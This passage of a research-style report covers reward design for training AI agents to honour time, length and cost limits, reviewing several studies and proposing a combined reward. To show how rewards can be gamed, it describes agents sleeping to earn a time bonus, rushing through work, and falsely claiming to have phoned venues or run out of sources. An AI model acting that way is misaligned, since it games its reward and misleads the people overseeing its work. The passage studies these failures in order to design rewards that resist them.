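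The evaluation counted only the 3,016 cases with average scores below 0.5 or above 2.5. The paper's main text mistakenly describes the low scores as votes for a new look-up. Under the paper's scoring system and in its appendix on training, a low score means answering directly, so it is unclear which group had 1,112 cases and which had 1,904.

The main measure gives the two groups equal weight:

alignment = ½ × (share of "look up" cases where the agent looked + share of "answer" cases where it answered)

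An agent that always looks things up scores 50%, and so does one that never looks things up. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps. With timestamps, the best score rose but stayed below 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often, whether or not people thought the old answer was fine. They also looked things up more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

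A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A detailed prompt, with examples of when a new look-up was and wasn't necessary, substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

Cheng and colleagues then trained five small open models with a form of direct preference optimization. This method shows a model two possible responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each pair, training reduces

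loss = −ln σ(g − δ), with δ = |S − 1.5|

Here σ is the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), *g* measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response, and *S* is the average human score. A unanimous vote gives δ = 1.5, so the model must strongly prefer the chosen response before the loss becomes small. An average score of 1.6 is almost a tie and gives δ = 0.1, so a slight preference is enough.

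The researchers trained the models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. They report "massive alignment gains" for all five. The test scenarios were new, so the models had learned something more general than facts about particular share prices or baggage rules.

A developer could apply this method to vague time limits by showing people two runs of the same task. One might stop after 12 minutes with an unconfirmed delivery date, and the other after 50 minutes with a confirmed one. People would choose the run they would have preferred if they had given the instruction. The task would need several versions, such as one with a customer on the phone and one with a week to spare. Otherwise, the model might learn that people prefer longer runs whatever the situation.

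Vague limits would produce many more close votes than TicToc's clearest cases do. Cheng and colleagues meant near-ties to have little influence on training, but when training starts and *g* is zero, their formula gives a case with δ = 0.1 almost two-thirds as much influence as a unanimous one. A developer who wants close votes to count for less should also give them less weight directly.

### Rewards for length, time and cost

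Preference training needs people to compare responses. Reinforcement learning can instead use a formula, which is convenient when the instruction contains a number. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model on mathematics problems that ended with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." The reward was

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − n|

where *N* is the requested number of tokens and *n* is the number used. A correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens in either direction earns 0.7. This encourages the model to fill the requested length even when it could solve the problem with less, as Aggarwal and Welleck point out.

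They trained a second version to treat *N* as a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (α × (N − n) + 0.5), with the second factor kept between 0 and 1

If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer exactly at the limit scores 0.5. One that uses 1,000 fewer tokens scores 0.8, and one that goes 1,000 over scores 0.2. A wrong answer scores nothing, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. This version matched or beat the exact-length model, sometimes with half as many tokens, and it fits "don't spend too long" much better.

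The exact-length model's average output on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the requested length, but long and short answers cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, though further training reduced it to 10%. Errors were larger on other subjects. The approach has since spread beyond research prototypes. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model from the South Korean company Naver, reports using both rewards, first the exact one and then the maximum.

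Because token limits don't control waiting, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, set limits in seconds. They gave a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters a timer it could consult, and trained it on worked examples with different time budgets. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

- Nothing for a late answer.
- A small fixed amount for an answer that is on time but wrong.
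- For an answer that is on time and correct, the fixed amount, a reward for accuracy, and a bonus proportional to sin(π/2 × t/T), where *t* is the time used and *T* is the limit.

During training, the researchers also scaled the reported writing time up or down to imitate faster and slower computers. This should teach the model to rely on the timer instead of assuming a constant speed. They then tested it with three-quarters of the time that each problem normally took. The table shows the share of answers that arrived on time:

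| Training | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Worked examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Worked examples, then rewards without a time limit | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Worked examples, then the time-based reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

The fully trained model was also 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the original under the shorter limit. Most of the improvement in punctuality came from the worked examples. The time-based reward added nothing on MATH and about seven points on AIME, which is only two problems out of 30. But rewards without a time limit undid much of what the examples had taught, so a developer who trains a punctual agent further should check that it stays punctual. Lin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed to teach a model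 to estimate its budget unless supervised examples came first.

The bonus would be a poor choice for training agents to act "promptly" because it rewards them for using more of their time. With an hour allowed, a correct answer after 12 minutes earns 31% of the maximum bonus, and the same answer after 54 minutes earns 99%. An agent could get the larger bonus by sleeping before it answers. The trained model didn't always use all its time. In one published example, it had 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem and finished in 1.36. But the incentive to delay would still exist in longer tasks.

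Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, instead charge the agent for each step. In one task, an agent has to answer a question from a data file without knowing how the file is formatted, though the filename offers a hint. It can test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it works. A wrong final answer earns nothing. A correct one earns

reward = (discount per test)^(number of tests) × (discount per code run)^(number of code runs)

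If each test has a discount factor of 0.9, three tests reduce the reward to 73% of its full value. The discounts varied between tasks, so the best strategy did too. When running code reduces the reward only slightly, it makes sense to guess the format and try it.

Training with this reward raised the average from 0.229 to 0.259, but the agent had learned only one fairly good habit, which was to test before running any code, whatever the costs. When given the probability of each format, estimated from the filename by a small separate model, the trained agent did adapt to the costs, and its average reward rose to 0.268. The gain is small, but a vague time limit requires this kind of adaptation.

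In a simpler game, one of three boxes held a prize. The agent could guess, or pay to check a box first. A Qwen model made the best choices in 94% of games when it was told the odds for each box, compared with 23% when it wasn't. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, since nobody could reliably choose well without knowing the odds. When the researchers turned off the model's reasoning, it made the best choices in only 20% of games, even with the odds.

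Agents can't reliably estimate the odds themselves. When Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Adjusting the stated confidence using past results reduced the error to about 3 points. In the supplier task, the harness could calculate how often the order record's dates for this supplier have been right. If the figure is 95%, the agent can often report the recorded date at once, but if it is 60%, waiting for the sales office is more likely to be worthwhile.

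### Designing a reward for vague terms

A vague instruction has no *N* or *T* to put in a formula. A suitable reward would have to combine the quality of the result, people's acceptance of the time spent, and a check that the agent gives a true account of why it stopped. One possible version is

reward = Q × A × H

*Q* is the quality of the result from 0 to 1, judged by people who don't know how long it took. *A* is the share of people who would accept waiting that long. *H* is 1 if the agent's account of why it stopped matches the harness's records and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the three means an agent can't make up for a false account or a useless result by being fast.

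*A* should count only the longest wait each person would accept, so that sleeping can't raise the score. Rushed work should lower *Q* instead.

In the earlier example of choosing a conference venue, five people would wait at most 40, 120, 160, 180 and 240 minutes. The table uses invented quality scores to compare this reward with two simpler ones. The "time used" reward is the share of a 150-minute limit that the agent uses, and the "brevity" reward is the share it leaves unused.

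| What the agent does | Minutes | Q | A | H | Time used | Brevity | Q × A × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first hall it finds | 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Compares several halls and checks access | 30 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Does the same work, then sleeps for two hours | 150 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Does the same work but falsely claims to have phoned the halls and run out of leads | 30 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

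Rewarding time used favours an agent that sleeps to fill the time, while rewarding brevity favours one that picks the first hall it finds. Neither reward penalises false claims. The combined reward favours an agent that spends 30 minutes comparing halls and reports its work honestly.

The reward also needs a term for money, because an agent could finish in 30 minutes by running fifty copies of a model at once.

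The hardest part to check is whether the agent's account is true. Harness logs can show whether the agent phoned anyone, received a reply or reached a time limit, but not whether it was right to judge further work pointless. To test that, the developer could let a sample of runs continue for another 20 minutes and see whether the result improves. Without this check, the agent might learn to say "I found no further useful sources" every time, since the developer could rarely disprove it from the logs.

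The limits from the survey behind *A* can also be wrong for a particular manager. If the agent occasionally asks after a task, "Was that too slow, too hasty or about right?", the developer can use the answers to gradually replace those limits with the manager's own.
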